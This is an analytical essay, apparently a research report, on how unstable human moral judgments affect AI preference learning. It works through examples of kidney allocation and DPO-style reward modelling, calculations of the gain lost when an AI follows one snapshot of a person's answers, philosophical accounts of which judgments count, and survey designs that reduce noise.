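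Inconsistent raters can also bias the result. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The paper concludes that less consistent raters judge more permissively, but random answers may be a simpler explanation. Random answers average about 50, so if careful raters put most of these requests well above 50, random answers would lower the average without anyone being permissive.

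Some ratings of AI output are very stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that when people rated the similarity of two AI replies, then rated the same pair again after a long delay with the order swapped, every repeat rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. But similarity is closer to a matter of fact than a preference is, and a one-point change around the middle of a preference scale could change which reply is preferred.

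### What choosing by one snapshot would cost

A simple calculation shows how much a person loses when an AI acts on the wrong day's answers. Suppose Ruth scores many possible rules for allocating kidneys on Monday and again on Thursday. Each score is a stable part plus that day's noise:

score on one day = stable part + noise

The stable part and the noise both follow bell curves, and Monday's noise is unrelated to Thursday's. Each day's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between the two days' scores across the rules. The stable part then has a variance of ρ, and each day's noise has a variance of 1 − ρ.

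An AI first picks two rules at random and chooses the one that Ruth scored higher on Monday. The difference between the two scores on Monday also has a correlation of ρ with the difference on Thursday, and the chance that one difference is positive and the other negative is

P(the two days disagree) = arccos(ρ)/π

Here arccos(ρ) is the angle whose cosine is ρ. If ρ is 0.66, the correlation found for sacrificial dilemmas, the angle is about 49 degrees out of 180, so the choices differ between days 27 per cent of the time. They differ half the time if ρ is 0 and never if ρ is 1.

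Now the AI chooses the best of many rules. The winner's score on Monday is m standard deviations above the average rule, where m is 1.54 for ten rules and 3.24 for 1,000. On Thursday, the same rule is worth only ρ · m to Ruth on average, because part of its high score was noise that doesn't recur. She could have had a rule worth m that day, so the AI has secured ρ, or 66 per cent, of the possible gain.

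Thursday's scores are no more authoritative than Monday's, so it may be fairer to judge the choice by only the stable part of each score. The winner is then still worth ρ · m on average, but the best available rule is worth only √ρ · m, because the stable parts vary less than the scores do. The share is therefore ρ/√ρ = √ρ, or 81 per cent.

The AI will also overestimate how much Ruth gains from its choice. Based on Monday's answers, it expects a gain of m, but she gets ρ · m, so the overestimate is (1 − ρ) · m.

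| Correlation (ρ) | Two options: days disagree | Share of gain, judged by the other day | Share of gain, judged by the stable part | Overestimate, 10 options | Overestimate, 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 71% | 0.77 | 1.62 |
| 0.66 | 27% | 66% | 81% | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| 0.85 | 18% | 85% | 92% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 95% | 97% | 0.08 | 0.16 |

(The overestimates are in standard deviations of the scores.)

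The share of the gain doesn't depend on the number of options. With 1,000 rules, the two days will usually produce different winners, but Monday's winner will still be a good rule on Thursday. The overestimate does grow with the number of options, because a larger search is more likely to find a rule that got a lucky score. A developer who checked the system only against Monday's answers would see the predicted gain and miss the shortfall on Thursday.

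### Noise compared with a systematic shift

Time of day has a small average effect on cheating (g = 0.056). An effect of that size would turn a 50–50 split of answers into about 52–48, although nobody has shown that choices between patients shift by that amount. An effect of 0.5, like some of those in the original morning morality experiments, would turn the same split into 69–31.

Suppose Ruth answers 1,000 questions about randomly chosen pairs, once in the morning and once in the evening, with ρ at 0.66. If the hour had no effect, about 270 of her answers would change, 135 in each direction. If in the evening she leaned 0.056 standard deviations further toward patients who had waited longer, about 270 would still change, with about 146 moving toward those patients and 124 away from them. Knowing the hour would barely help the developer predict which of her answers would change.

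If tiredness or mood raised or lowered all of Ruth's scores equally, her choices would stay the same, because the same option would still score highest. Her state can affect what an AI does only if it changes some options' scores more than others.

Small shifts matter more when a developer combines answers from many people, because noise in individual answers tends to cancel out but a shift that affects everyone does not. If the same people answer in the morning and again in the evening, noise typically changes their average by √(0.68/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of people. That is smaller than the 0.056 shift once n is a little over 200. With 1,000 people it is 0.026, about half the size of the shift. So a team building an AI for Ruth alone can mostly ignore the average effect of the hour, but one surveying thousands of people should avoid asking them all late in the evening.

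This comparison covers only average shifts, not opposite reactions that cancel out across people.

### How far to trust the figure of 0.66

The biggest weakness of the calculation is that 0.66 is the wrong kind of correlation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated it across people for each dilemma, so it measures whether people who are more willing than others to push the man off the bridge stay that way. The calculation needs a correlation across one person's options, which would measure whether the rules Ruth prefers on Monday are the ones she prefers on Thursday.

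The correlation across people can be very different from the correlation across each person's options. If everyone has nearly the same view of ten rules but thinks some are excellent and others terrible, the first will be low for each rule and the second will be close to 1. If people differ a lot from each other but each finds the ten rules about equally good, the reverse will be true.

The session models from the first kidney experiments give a rough estimate of the relevant correlation. They disagree on 15 to 20 per cent of random comparisons, so the formula implies that their scores correlate at about 0.80 to 0.89. An AI that used one session would therefore secure 80 to 89 per cent of the gain, as scored by another session's model. More answers per session would raise this estimate. However, fitted models average out some of the noise in single answers, so an AI that copied individual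 judgments without fitting a model could do worse.

The correlation also depends on which options the AI considers. Suppose ρ is 0.66 across all the rules, and an assistant draws up a shortlist of good ones. The stable parts vary less within the shortlist, but Ruth's noise is as large as before. If the variance of the stable parts falls to a quarter, the correlation drops to about 0.33 and two snapshots disagree on 39 per cent of the pairs. Filtering out the obviously bad options therefore leaves the person with the comparisons on which snapshots are least reliable, though the differences at stake are also smaller.

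Two other assumptions could make the result too optimistic. The first is that noise follows a bell curve. If Ruth occasionally misreads a rule and scores it absurdly high, a search through thousands of rules will tend to find those mistakes, and the share of the gain it secures could fall toward zero. The second is that noise on different days is unrelated. During a bad month, Ruth's scores on Monday and Thursday may agree with each other but both differ from her usual views.

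### Are reversals only near-ties?

The most reassuring interpretation of the evidence, which is partly right, is that people reverse their choices only when two options are almost equally good, so the divergence does them little harm.

The calculation already includes some of this effect. At ρ = 0.66, the two days disagree more often about options that are close together. Thursday's scores for the two options differ by an average of 0.71 standard deviations when the days disagree, compared with 1.28 when they agree. The typical reversal therefore involves a difference more than half as large as the typical stable choice, which is too large to call a tie.

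Keswani and colleagues have better evidence for near-ties than the earlier kidney experiments did. They estimated people's weights only from pairs that didn't repeat, which avoids the circularity in the earlier analysis. People were still less consistent on pairs that were close according to their own weights, and this was true of all six.

They were also less consistent if they considered more features. Someone who weighs eight features will often find that they favor different options, so the choice is harder than it would be for someone who considers only the years of life gained. Some instability may therefore result from considering more of the relevant facts, and choosing the most consistent people to train an AI would tend to select those with the simplest rules.

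Near-ties are harder to square with the size of the reversals on the sacrificial dilemmas. Someone with almost no preference should move only two points, the minimum for a reversal, but the average reversal was about three and a half. The published averages and standard deviations imply that at most about 40 per cent of the reversals were two-point moves. In the rest, people moved at least from a mild view on one side to a firmer view on the other.

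Even strong preferences about AI replies are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a reply "much better" preferred it again three days later in 34 of 46 cases (74 per cent). Those who had called a reply "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 cases (59 per cent). Slight preferences would be less stable if many of them were near-ties, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

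Someone who is evenly divided overall can still give very different answers on different days. An indifferent person sees little reason to prefer either patient and should give weak answers both times, but a person who is torn sees strong reasons on both sides and may answer 2 or 6 depending on which reason is more vivid that day. If Ruth is torn in this way, she may rate the two patients equally on average even though each of her answers is emphatic. Either choice is then equally good by her average ratings, but an AI that follows one day's answer makes a serious mistake according to her view on the other day.

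When a person is torn, an AI would also decide her cases differently than she would. Suppose Ruth is allocating kidneys, and she favours the patient who has waited longest 55 per cent of the time and the patient with the most years of life to gain the other 45. If she decided 1,000 such cases one by one, about 550 kidneys would go to the first kind of patient and 450 to the second. A model that always picks the patient with the higher score would give all 1,000 to the same kind, and her answers in a single session could determine which.

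## Which of a person's changing judgments should count?

No rule for choosing among a person's conflicting judgments works in every case, but the reason a judgment changed is usually a better guide than how calm the person was or which answer came first. The rules that philosophers and economists have proposed tend to fail on close questions, where people waver most.

What the judgment is about also matters. A diner's tastes can change without anyone needing to decide which is correct. But the two kidney patients are the same on both days, so one of Ruth's two answers is wrong unless the patients have equal claims.

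### The cool hour

The idea that calm judgments have special authority often goes back to a phrase from the English clergyman Joseph Butler. In a sermon published in 1726, he wrote that when we "sit down in a cool hour", we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not unhappy. Darwall, in *History of Modern Ethics*, doubts that Butler believed this. The passage begins "let it be allowed", and Butler may have granted the point only to persuade selfish readers that kindness was not against their interests. In any case, Butler was describing which reasons satisfy a calm person, not claiming that a calm answer to a particular question is better than a heated one.

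Henry Sidgwick borrowed the phrase "cool hour" in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) for a different conclusion. He thought that in a cool hour we can justify the value we place on things like knowledge and beauty only by their contribution to the happiness of all beings that can feel. In an influential definition, he also described a person's good as what they would want now if they correctly foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every option. This definition requires information and imagination but doesn't mention calm.

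Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, wanted to test principles of justice against "considered judgments", meaning those people make in conditions that favour good judgment. He would set aside judgments people make hesitantly, when they are "upset or frightened", or when they stand to gain from the answer. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds judgments people make when they are tired or drunk.

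Rawls treated considered judgments as only a starting point. He expected even these to contain some "irregularities and distortions", and proposed that people adjust their principles and judgments to each other until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Someone may therefore end up rejecting even a judgment they made while calm.

Rawls set a stricter test in an earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). A considered judgment has to concern a real conflict of interests, follow a careful inquiry into the facts, and feel certain to the person making it. It also has to be stable, so if competent judges decide similar cases "one way one day, and another the next", none of those judgments count. Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas would fail this test because the dilemmas are hypothetical and people's answers to them are unstable.

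Ruth's answers about the kidney would fail too, but someone still has to get the kidney. Rawls's method helps somewhat, because principles that fit the clear cases can also apply to the unclear ones. Patient A would gain ten more years of life than Patient B, who has waited six years longer. So Ruth should choose B if a year of waiting counts for more than about 1.7 years of life, and A if it counts for less. Her firm judgments about other patients might show that a year of waiting is worth between half a year and three years of life. That range would settle many cases, but not this one, because 1.7 falls inside it.

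Excluding hesitant judgments is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the objection that leaving them out could distort a person's moral outlook further. Someone with far-right convictions may feel a faint, uncertain sympathy for equality. If only confident judgments count, this person will never find out whether good arguments support that sympathy.

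Excluding judgments made in a bad mood is easier to defend, but it would probably remove little of the instability that researchers have measured. Moods induced in the laboratory and the time of day have small average effects, and people often reverse their answers without any known change in their state.

### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers ask what Ruth would want if she knew everything relevant and thought about it clearly, rather than looking for the best moment to ask her. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if a person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly considering the relevant facts. If Ruth would stop favouring Patient B once she fully took in what ten extra years of life mean, her preference for B would not be rational in Brandt's sense.

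Peter Railton's version in *Moral Realism* (1986) is more like advice. He describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him, whatever he wants.

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what a fully rational version of themselves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. This version has no false beliefs, knows all the relevant facts, and has desires that fit together. Smith also thinks all fully rational people would agree about what to do in the same circumstances.

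Following a calm person's advice gives a different result from copying what that person would do. Smith gives the example of a squash player who is furious after losing. A calm player would walk over and shake the winner's hand, but if the furious player tried that, he might hit the winner with his racket. A rational adviser, who doesn't share his anger but takes it into account, would tell him to leave the court.

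David Sobel and Connie Rosati, writing separately in the mid-1990s, questioned whether a single adviser could know enough. Sobel argues that a fair comparison of possible lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that one person can't have all of this knowledge at once. An adviser who knows how the rest of society lives can't experience the life of an Amish person who lacks that knowledge. The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forgetting the others each time, but would then have to compare them from memory, and that comparison might not be fair. Rosati argues that appreciating a particular life takes a particular personality, and nobody could have all the necessary personalities at once. Even if someone could, Ruth might reasonably ask why such a strange being's wishes should decide what is good for her.

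These objections are strongest for choices between whole ways of life. Ruth's adviser doesn't need to have been both a monk and a soldier to choose between two kidney patients, but a similar problem remains on a smaller scale. Ruth may best grasp what seven years of waiting is like when she is sad, and what twenty more years of life are worth when she is cheerful. If the adviser considers the case in both moods, her verdict may depend on which mood came last. And if the patients' claims are almost equal, knowing more may leave her just as torn.

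### The case against the calm self

A calm person can miss reasons that an upset person notices. Someone who feels nothing while watching a guard beat a prisoner is calm, but that doesn't make them a better judge of the guard's actions. Similarly, grief for a friend who died waiting for a kidney may help Ruth give a long wait the weight it deserves, while gloom about a lost football match gives her no information about the patients. A rule that excludes everything people say when upset would treat both kinds of sadness alike.

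Calm people are also bad at predicting what they will want when they aren't calm. The economist George Loewenstein called this the hot–cold empathy gap. In a small 1984 study, Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 pregnant women how they felt about avoiding pain and avoiding anaesthesia during childbirth. A month before the birth and in early labour, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour their preferences shifted toward avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they shifted back.

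It isn't obvious which answer a doctor should follow. The women gave the same answer before and after the birth, which suggests a settled preference. But they weren't in pain either time, and afterwards they may have forgotten how bad it was. The empathy gap doesn't show that people judge better in a heated state either, because people in that state are also bad at predicting what they will want once they calm down.

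Still, the woman in labour has a claim to be heard that Ruth lacks on Thursday evening, because her pain is part of what she is deciding about and she knows it better than anyone. Ruth's tiredness or gloom won't affect what happens to either patient. So the empathy gap is a good reason to listen to people in heated states about what they are going through, but a much weaker reason to trust their moral judgments about others.

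### Respecting only the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed a way for economists to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict. One option is "unambiguously" better than a second if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices between the two conflict, the method ranks neither above the other.

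To apply this, an economist has to separate what people are choosing from the conditions in which they choose. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so colour belongs to the option. The time at which Ruth decides is only a condition of her choice, because it isn't a feature of the patients. Bernheim and Rangel count hunger as part of the outcome because food is worth more to a hungry person, so someone who wants soup when hungry and nothing when full isn't being inconsistent.

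By this test, Ruth's tiredness is only a condition of her choice. She picked Patient A on Monday and Patient B on Thursday, so neither is unambiguously better. But suppose a third patient would gain only five years and has waited only one year. If Ruth never picks this patient when A is available, A is unambiguously better. The method can exclude bad options even when it can't identify the best one. It can also set limits on how much something is worth. In a later paper, Bernheim describes someone who would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the choice is presented. The object is then worth at least $3 and at most $5 to that person.

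The method becomes less useful as people answer more often, because a single stray answer creates a conflict. If Ruth chooses Patient A 95 per cent of the time, the chance that her answers conflict is about 10 per cent after two rounds and 64 per cent after twenty. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, most participants changed their choice at least once on each difficult pair, so the method would give no verdict for them.

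One remedy is to leave out some of the choices, but this brings back the dispute about calm. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet set in, while others would trust the later one because only then does the person fully appreciate the reward. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices can't settle which view is right.

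In a later paper, Bernheim would leave out only choices that rest on a misunderstanding. If a woman chooses a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, her choice doesn't show which fruit she likes. By the same rule, Ruth's Thursday answer shouldn't count if she misread the waiting times because she was tired. But if she understood the facts and gave them different weights, both answers stand. Bernheim also doubts that people have a complete set of "true preferences" in their heads. He thinks it more likely that they weigh things up only when someone asks, and that the weights depend on the situation.

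Using either version for moral questions raises another problem. Bernheim defers to people's choices about their own lives partly because they know how they feel, while others can only guess. Ruth has no such private knowledge about which patient should get the kidney.

### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who has to decide on behalf of all of them. Pettigrew argues that it should use its own beliefs about the world, but take a weighted average of what the different selves value:

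combined value = w1 · (value to self 1) + w2 · (value to self 2) + ...

where the weights w1, w2 and so on add up to 1.

Suppose Ruth gives the kidney case a 3 on Monday and a 6 on Thursday, on the seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and higher ratings favour Patient B. With equal weights the average is 4.5, which slightly favours B. The average favours Patient A only if the Monday rating gets more than two thirds of the weight.

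Pettigrew finds almost no rules of rationality for setting the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories, beliefs and values, or because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. This may help someone choosing a career who expects to have different values in twenty years. But Ruth's Monday and Thursday selves share almost all their memories and beliefs, so this advice gives her little reason to favour either.

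Even for longer-term choices, the weights can be hard to justify. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. He knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's suggestion favours Fernando's present values, so he should commit the money. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows her to give those later values more weight, but doesn't require it.

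Pettigrew also admits that the answer can depend on how finely the options are described. In one example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, and expects his values to change as he learns whether she is an introvert. If he treats "adopting Sophie" as a single outcome, it is worth 2 to each of his selves, and not adopting is worth 1. If he treats adopting an introvert and adopting an extrovert as separate outcomes, and weights his selves equally, the combined value of adopting falls to 0. He replies that one level of description is the right one.

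It is also unclear whether a passing mood creates a new self. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, accepts that some changes in values are short-lived. But he also discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to see a priest. Brandt held that past desires should not count in a decision, and suggested that Bill could ignore his new desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew objects that Bill would then have no values left to act on.

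Pettigrew thinks Bill's values probably haven't changed and terror has only interfered with how they guide his actions, much as someone can reach for another chocolate while still caring more about their health. He points to the inner conflict people feel when they are tempted, which would be hard to explain if their values had simply switched. On this view, an answer Ruth gave in a panic might not deserve any weight. But if she felt no conflict on Thursday and simply found Patient B's claim stronger, this test gives no reason to ignore her answer.

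### Does instability undermine moral intuitions?

When people change their moral judgments without a reason, it is unclear why they should trust either judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people. Many philosophers think both people should become less confident, since neither has a reason to dismiss the other. Someone who gives opposite answers on different days "effectively disagrees with themselves over time", and can hardly claim to have been more competent on one day than on the other.

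The argument is aimed especially at intuitionists, who believe that some moral judgments are justified even if the person can't give an argument for them. A common defence is that the process behind these intuitions is reliable, just as people can reliably recognise a face without knowing how they do it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a process that gives opposite answers to the same question for no good reason can't be reliable.

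That conclusion is too strong, because a process can be inconsistent and still be right most of the time. When someone gives two opposite answers, at least one is wrong. The 14 per cent reversal rate for the sacrificial dilemmas therefore means that at least 7 per cent of the answers were wrong, but it is compatible with about 93 per cent being right. (The true error rate could be much higher, since people can also be consistently wrong.)

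The argument is much stronger when applied to a particular question on which someone knows they have changed their mind for no reason. They have given one answer each way and have no more reason to trust the first than the second. Ruth therefore has good reason to doubt both of her answers about the kidney, but not to doubt that torturing someone for fun is wrong, if she has never wavered about that.

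Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider a similar reply, that 46 per cent of their participants never reversed a judgment. They answer that a judgment needs to be more reliable when a mistake would do more harm, just as an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard. Moral judgments can decide who lives, so they may need to be highly reliable, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that nobody knows how reliable.

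Another reply is that philosophers and other experts may be more consistent than the public. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong leave this possibility open because they did not test philosophers, but other research has found that some irrelevant factors that influence ordinary people's judgments also influence philosophers' judgments.

Intuitionists can also say that they never claimed certainty about hard cases. W. D. Ross, one of the best-known, thought that general duties such as keeping promises were self-evident, but that judgments about what to do when duties conflict were only probable opinions. Sacrificial dilemmas are designed to create such conflicts, so Ross would have expected people to be unsure about them. This is a good defence of Ross's own view, but it doesn't help philosophers who use intuitions about such cases to choose between moral theories. People's agreement with general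 moral statements isn't perfectly stable either, although many of the statements used to test this are more controversial than the duty to keep a promise.

Finally, people may have a reason to dismiss one of their own answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong allow for this when someone answered in circumstances known to distort judgment. If Ruth was drunk on Thursday, she can reasonably trust Monday's answer more. But they found little sign of reasoned changes in their study and did not record who was drunk or exhausted, so it is unclear how many of the reversals could be resolved this way.

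### One case, four rules

Suppose again that Ruth was calm on Monday and rated the kidney case 3, leaning toward Patient A. On Thursday she was upset and rated it 6, favouring Patient B. In one version, she was upset because her team had lost. In the other, she had just visited a friend on dialysis and seen what waiting for a kidney involves. On Saturday, someone shows her both answers and asks which she stands by. The table gives the choice under each rule, with plausible guesses for her Saturday answer.

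| Rule | Her team lost | She visited a friend on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest answer before Saturday | B | B |
| Follow the calmest answer | A | A |
| Average the two ratings equally | B, narrowly | B, narrowly |
| Follow the answer she endorses on Saturday | Probably A | Probably B |

Following the latest answer makes sense when people change their minds for good reasons. The law treats wills this way. The latest one normally replaces any earlier one, but only if the person was of sound mind when they made it. But if Ruth's answers vary at random, Thursday's is no better than Monday's. The rule also lets whoever decides when to stop asking influence which answer counts.

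Choosing the calmest answer gives the right result for the football match but ignores what Ruth learned from her friend. It also doesn't help if she was equally calm both times, which may be common.

Averaging works best against noise, but in the football version it reduces the effect of an irrelevant mood without removing it. It also gives more influence to emphatic answers, and people may be more emphatic when they are upset. If Ruth had given a 5 on Thursday instead of a 6, the average would have been exactly 4, and the rule would have produced no answer.

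Only the Saturday question lets Ruth consider why her answer changed. She can dismiss Thursday's answer if it came from a football match and keep it if it came from seeing her friend. This is the best of the four rules when she knows what caused the change, but people are often wrong about their own reasons.

Saturday's answer also reflects Ruth's judgment at only one moment. She may endorse Monday's answer on Saturday and Thursday's on Sunday, or stand by whichever answer fits her mood at the time. Asking her repeatedly may never settle which answer should count.

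Her endorsement could also result from the influence in question. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people toward one of them. A common test is whether people approve of the nudge afterwards. Paul and Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that some nudges lead people to choices that change their values, and that these people may approve only because of that change. If Ruth joined a campaign for patients on long waiting lists after Thursday, she might endorse Thursday's answer only because the campaign had changed her values.

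Ruth may also endorse neither answer and say that the patients have equal claims, so the choice should be made by coin toss. Following her latest or calmest answer would completely miss this view, and averaging her answers to 4.5 would reflect it only weakly.

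## How can preferences be elicited so that the moment matters less?

Asking people on three or four occasions, in different states of mood and fatigue, and combining their answers removes much of the noise found in a single sitting. Each sitting takes about twenty minutes, and many people drop out. Combining answers also can't correct for a shift that affects every sitting, or for a system that chooses when to ask.

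### Averaging over sessions

In the earlier model of Ruth's scores for rules about kidneys, each day's score was a stable part with variance ρ plus fresh noise with variance 1 − ρ. Averaging over k days leaves the stable part unchanged and cuts the variance of the noise to (1 − ρ)/k. Two such averages therefore have a correlation of

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which also gave the earlier estimate for combining five sittings of a risk task. The table starts from a single-session correlation of 0.66.

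| Sessions averaged | Correlation between two averages | Two options: averages disagree | Share of gain, judged by the stable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 27% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 21% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 17% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 14% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 10% | 98% |

The second session adds eight percentage points to the share of the gain, while the fourth and fifth together add only three. Those last two also take up participants' time, and many people don't complete them. Sessions in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study took about 22 minutes on average. About four fifths of the people they analysed completed a fourth session, but only a third completed all five. In Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, 57 and 35 per cent of recruits answered all 600 questions over ten sessions.

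Three sessions therefore seem a sensible default for a survey of volunteers. Someone whose AI assistant will make decisions for them for years has more reason to complete ten. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session can be enough when people are likely to have clear preferences, or when little depends on the answer.

The gambling experiments suggest that most noise comes and goes within minutes. If that is also true of moral questions, repeating them within one sitting would work almost as well as repeating them on separate days, and fewer participants would drop out. Spreading the sessions out would then mainly guard against states that last all day.

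### A schedule that varies the state

Averaging helps less if every session takes place in the same state. Suppose that 0.10 of Ruth's noise variance of 0.34 comes from how she reacts to evenings, and the rest varies independently between sessions. If all five sessions are at 9 p.m., averaging doesn't reduce the effect of evenings, because it is the same each time. Her average then achieves 90 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 95 per cent if the sessions take place in five unrelated states. Even an unlimited number of evening sessions would achieve only 93 per cent, slightly less than four sessions in unrelated states.

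A retest would not reveal the problem. Two averages of five evening sessions correlate at 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the varied schedule, because both evening averages contain the same bias, so a developer who chose the schedule with more consistent results would choose the worse one.

A better schedule for Ruth would be Monday at 9 a.m., Thursday at 9 p.m., the following Tuesday at 9 p.m. and the Saturday after that at 9 a.m. Comparing the two mornings with each other, and the two evenings with each other, shows how much her answers vary when the hour is the same. The order (morning, evening, evening, morning) keeps steady practice effects from looking like an effect of the hour.

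The developer can't schedule a bad mood or a sleepless night, so he or she should begin each session by asking the participant how she slept, how she feels and why. If all four sessions follow good nights, the developer could add one after a bad night.

### Repeating questions within a session

Repeating a question both within and across sessions helps separate momentary wavering from longer-lasting changes. In an invented example, two people see the same pair of patients twice in each of five sessions.

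| Person | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A, B | B, A | A, B | A, A | B, A |
| Sam | A, A | B, B | A, A | A, A | B, B |

Ruth and Sam both choose Patient A six times out of ten, so both would score 60 per cent on the stability measure in the kidney studies. But Ruth contradicts herself within four of the five sessions, while Sam's answers change only between sessions. Ruth wavers from minute to minute, so asking her more questions in one sitting would help. Sam's answer seems to depend on something that lasts for a whole session, so only more sessions would help.

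A few pairs with an obvious answer show whether Ruth is careless. If she gets those right every time, she is probably torn about the difficult pair rather than clicking at random. Sam may remember his first answer, which is harder to rule out. Putting more questions between the first time he sees the pair and the repeat would make that less likely.

Developers can also compare only answers given at about the same time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method for people who score an AI agent's behaviour as they watch it. Because their standards drift, the method compares only scores from the same short period. It also treats differences of less than 5 per cent of the scale as no preference. This removes the effect of a mood that lowers every score equally, but not of one that changes which option a person prefers.

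### What to do when answers conflict

Letting people say they are undecided has the best evidence. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin, and they did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

When people had to choose between two patients, 83 per cent of their answers went to the more popular one. In the group that could also answer that they were undecided, the share was 89 per cent if undecided answers are left out as missing votes, and 77 per cent if each counts as half a vote for each patient. To reach 83 per cent, about 71 per cent of the undecided answers would have to go to the more popular patient. So people who would rather flip a coin often lean towards one patient, and a forced choice records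 that preference without showing that they were reluctant to choose.

Whether people can choose a coin toss matters when their preference is slight. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose between the patients, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin toss when it was offered. An AI trained on the forced choices would put the lighter drinker first every time.

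Offering a coin flip takes almost no extra time, but about 30 per cent of the answers then favour neither patient. These undecided answers also don't all mean the same thing. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to 106 people who used the coin. For 29 of them, the best-fitting model was one in which people flip it when the patients' claims are close, and for another 22 it was one in which they flip it when both claims are strong. The researchers did not test whether the option reduces reversals, and people may also waver between "Patient A" and "undecided".

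Asking people to confirm an answer immediately does little except catch slips. Boerstler and colleagues' participants almost never changed a choice when asked to confirm it, even on the difficult pairs that they often answered differently at other times.

Asking again on a different day should help more. Suppose Ruth chooses A 80 per cent of the time and B otherwise, and the AI acts only if her answers on two different days agree. Both answers will be A 64 per cent of the time and B 4 per cent, so 94 per cent of the confirmed answers will be her usual one. But 32 per cent of questions will stay unresolved, and so will any that people don't come back to answer again.

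Showing Ruth both answers and asking which she endorses takes less work, because it requires follow-up only where she contradicted herself. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to some participants but did not try it. It would be wise to hide which answer came first, so she doesn't just defer to the latest, and to let her reject both.

There is only weak evidence that asking people for their reasons separates reasoned changes from noise. In the dilemma study, people who said they had changed their minds changed their answers about as often as everyone else. Keswani and colleagues asked people to explain their strategy only at the end of the fifth session, so the explanations aren't about any particular reversal. Asking people when they reverse an answer would be more useful, especially if they give reasons that someone can check, such as "I misread the waiting time".

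### Two opposite corrections

A developer who can't ask people again has to correct for unstable answers while fitting the preference model. Two common corrections treat an old answer that conflicts with a new one in opposite ways. Both modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of replies.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give more weight to recent answers. An answer from n steps before the latest gets weight γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, the latest answer counts fully, the one before it counts half, and the one before that counts a quarter.

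Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead assume that each recorded answer has the same chance ε of being the opposite of the true one. If L(answer) is the model's usual penalty for failing to fit an answer, they replace it with

((1 − ε) · L(recorded answer) − ε · L(opposite answer)) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the penalty the model would have received without any flipped answers. The correction ignores when people answered.

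Suppose Ruth and Tara each answer the same question ten times. The last two columns show Patient B's share of support after each correction, with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2.

| Person | Answers, oldest first | Uncorrected | Recent answers weighted | Noise-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who wavers at random | A A B A A A B A A B | 30% | 57% | 17% |
| Tara, who changed her mind | A A A A A A A B B B | 30% | 88% | 17% |

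Recency weighting works for Tara but not for Ruth, whose last answer happened to be B. The noise-robust correction works for Ruth, but it treats the three answers that reflect Tara's new view as mistakes. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend reweighting for legitimate changes and noise-robust fitting for random ones.

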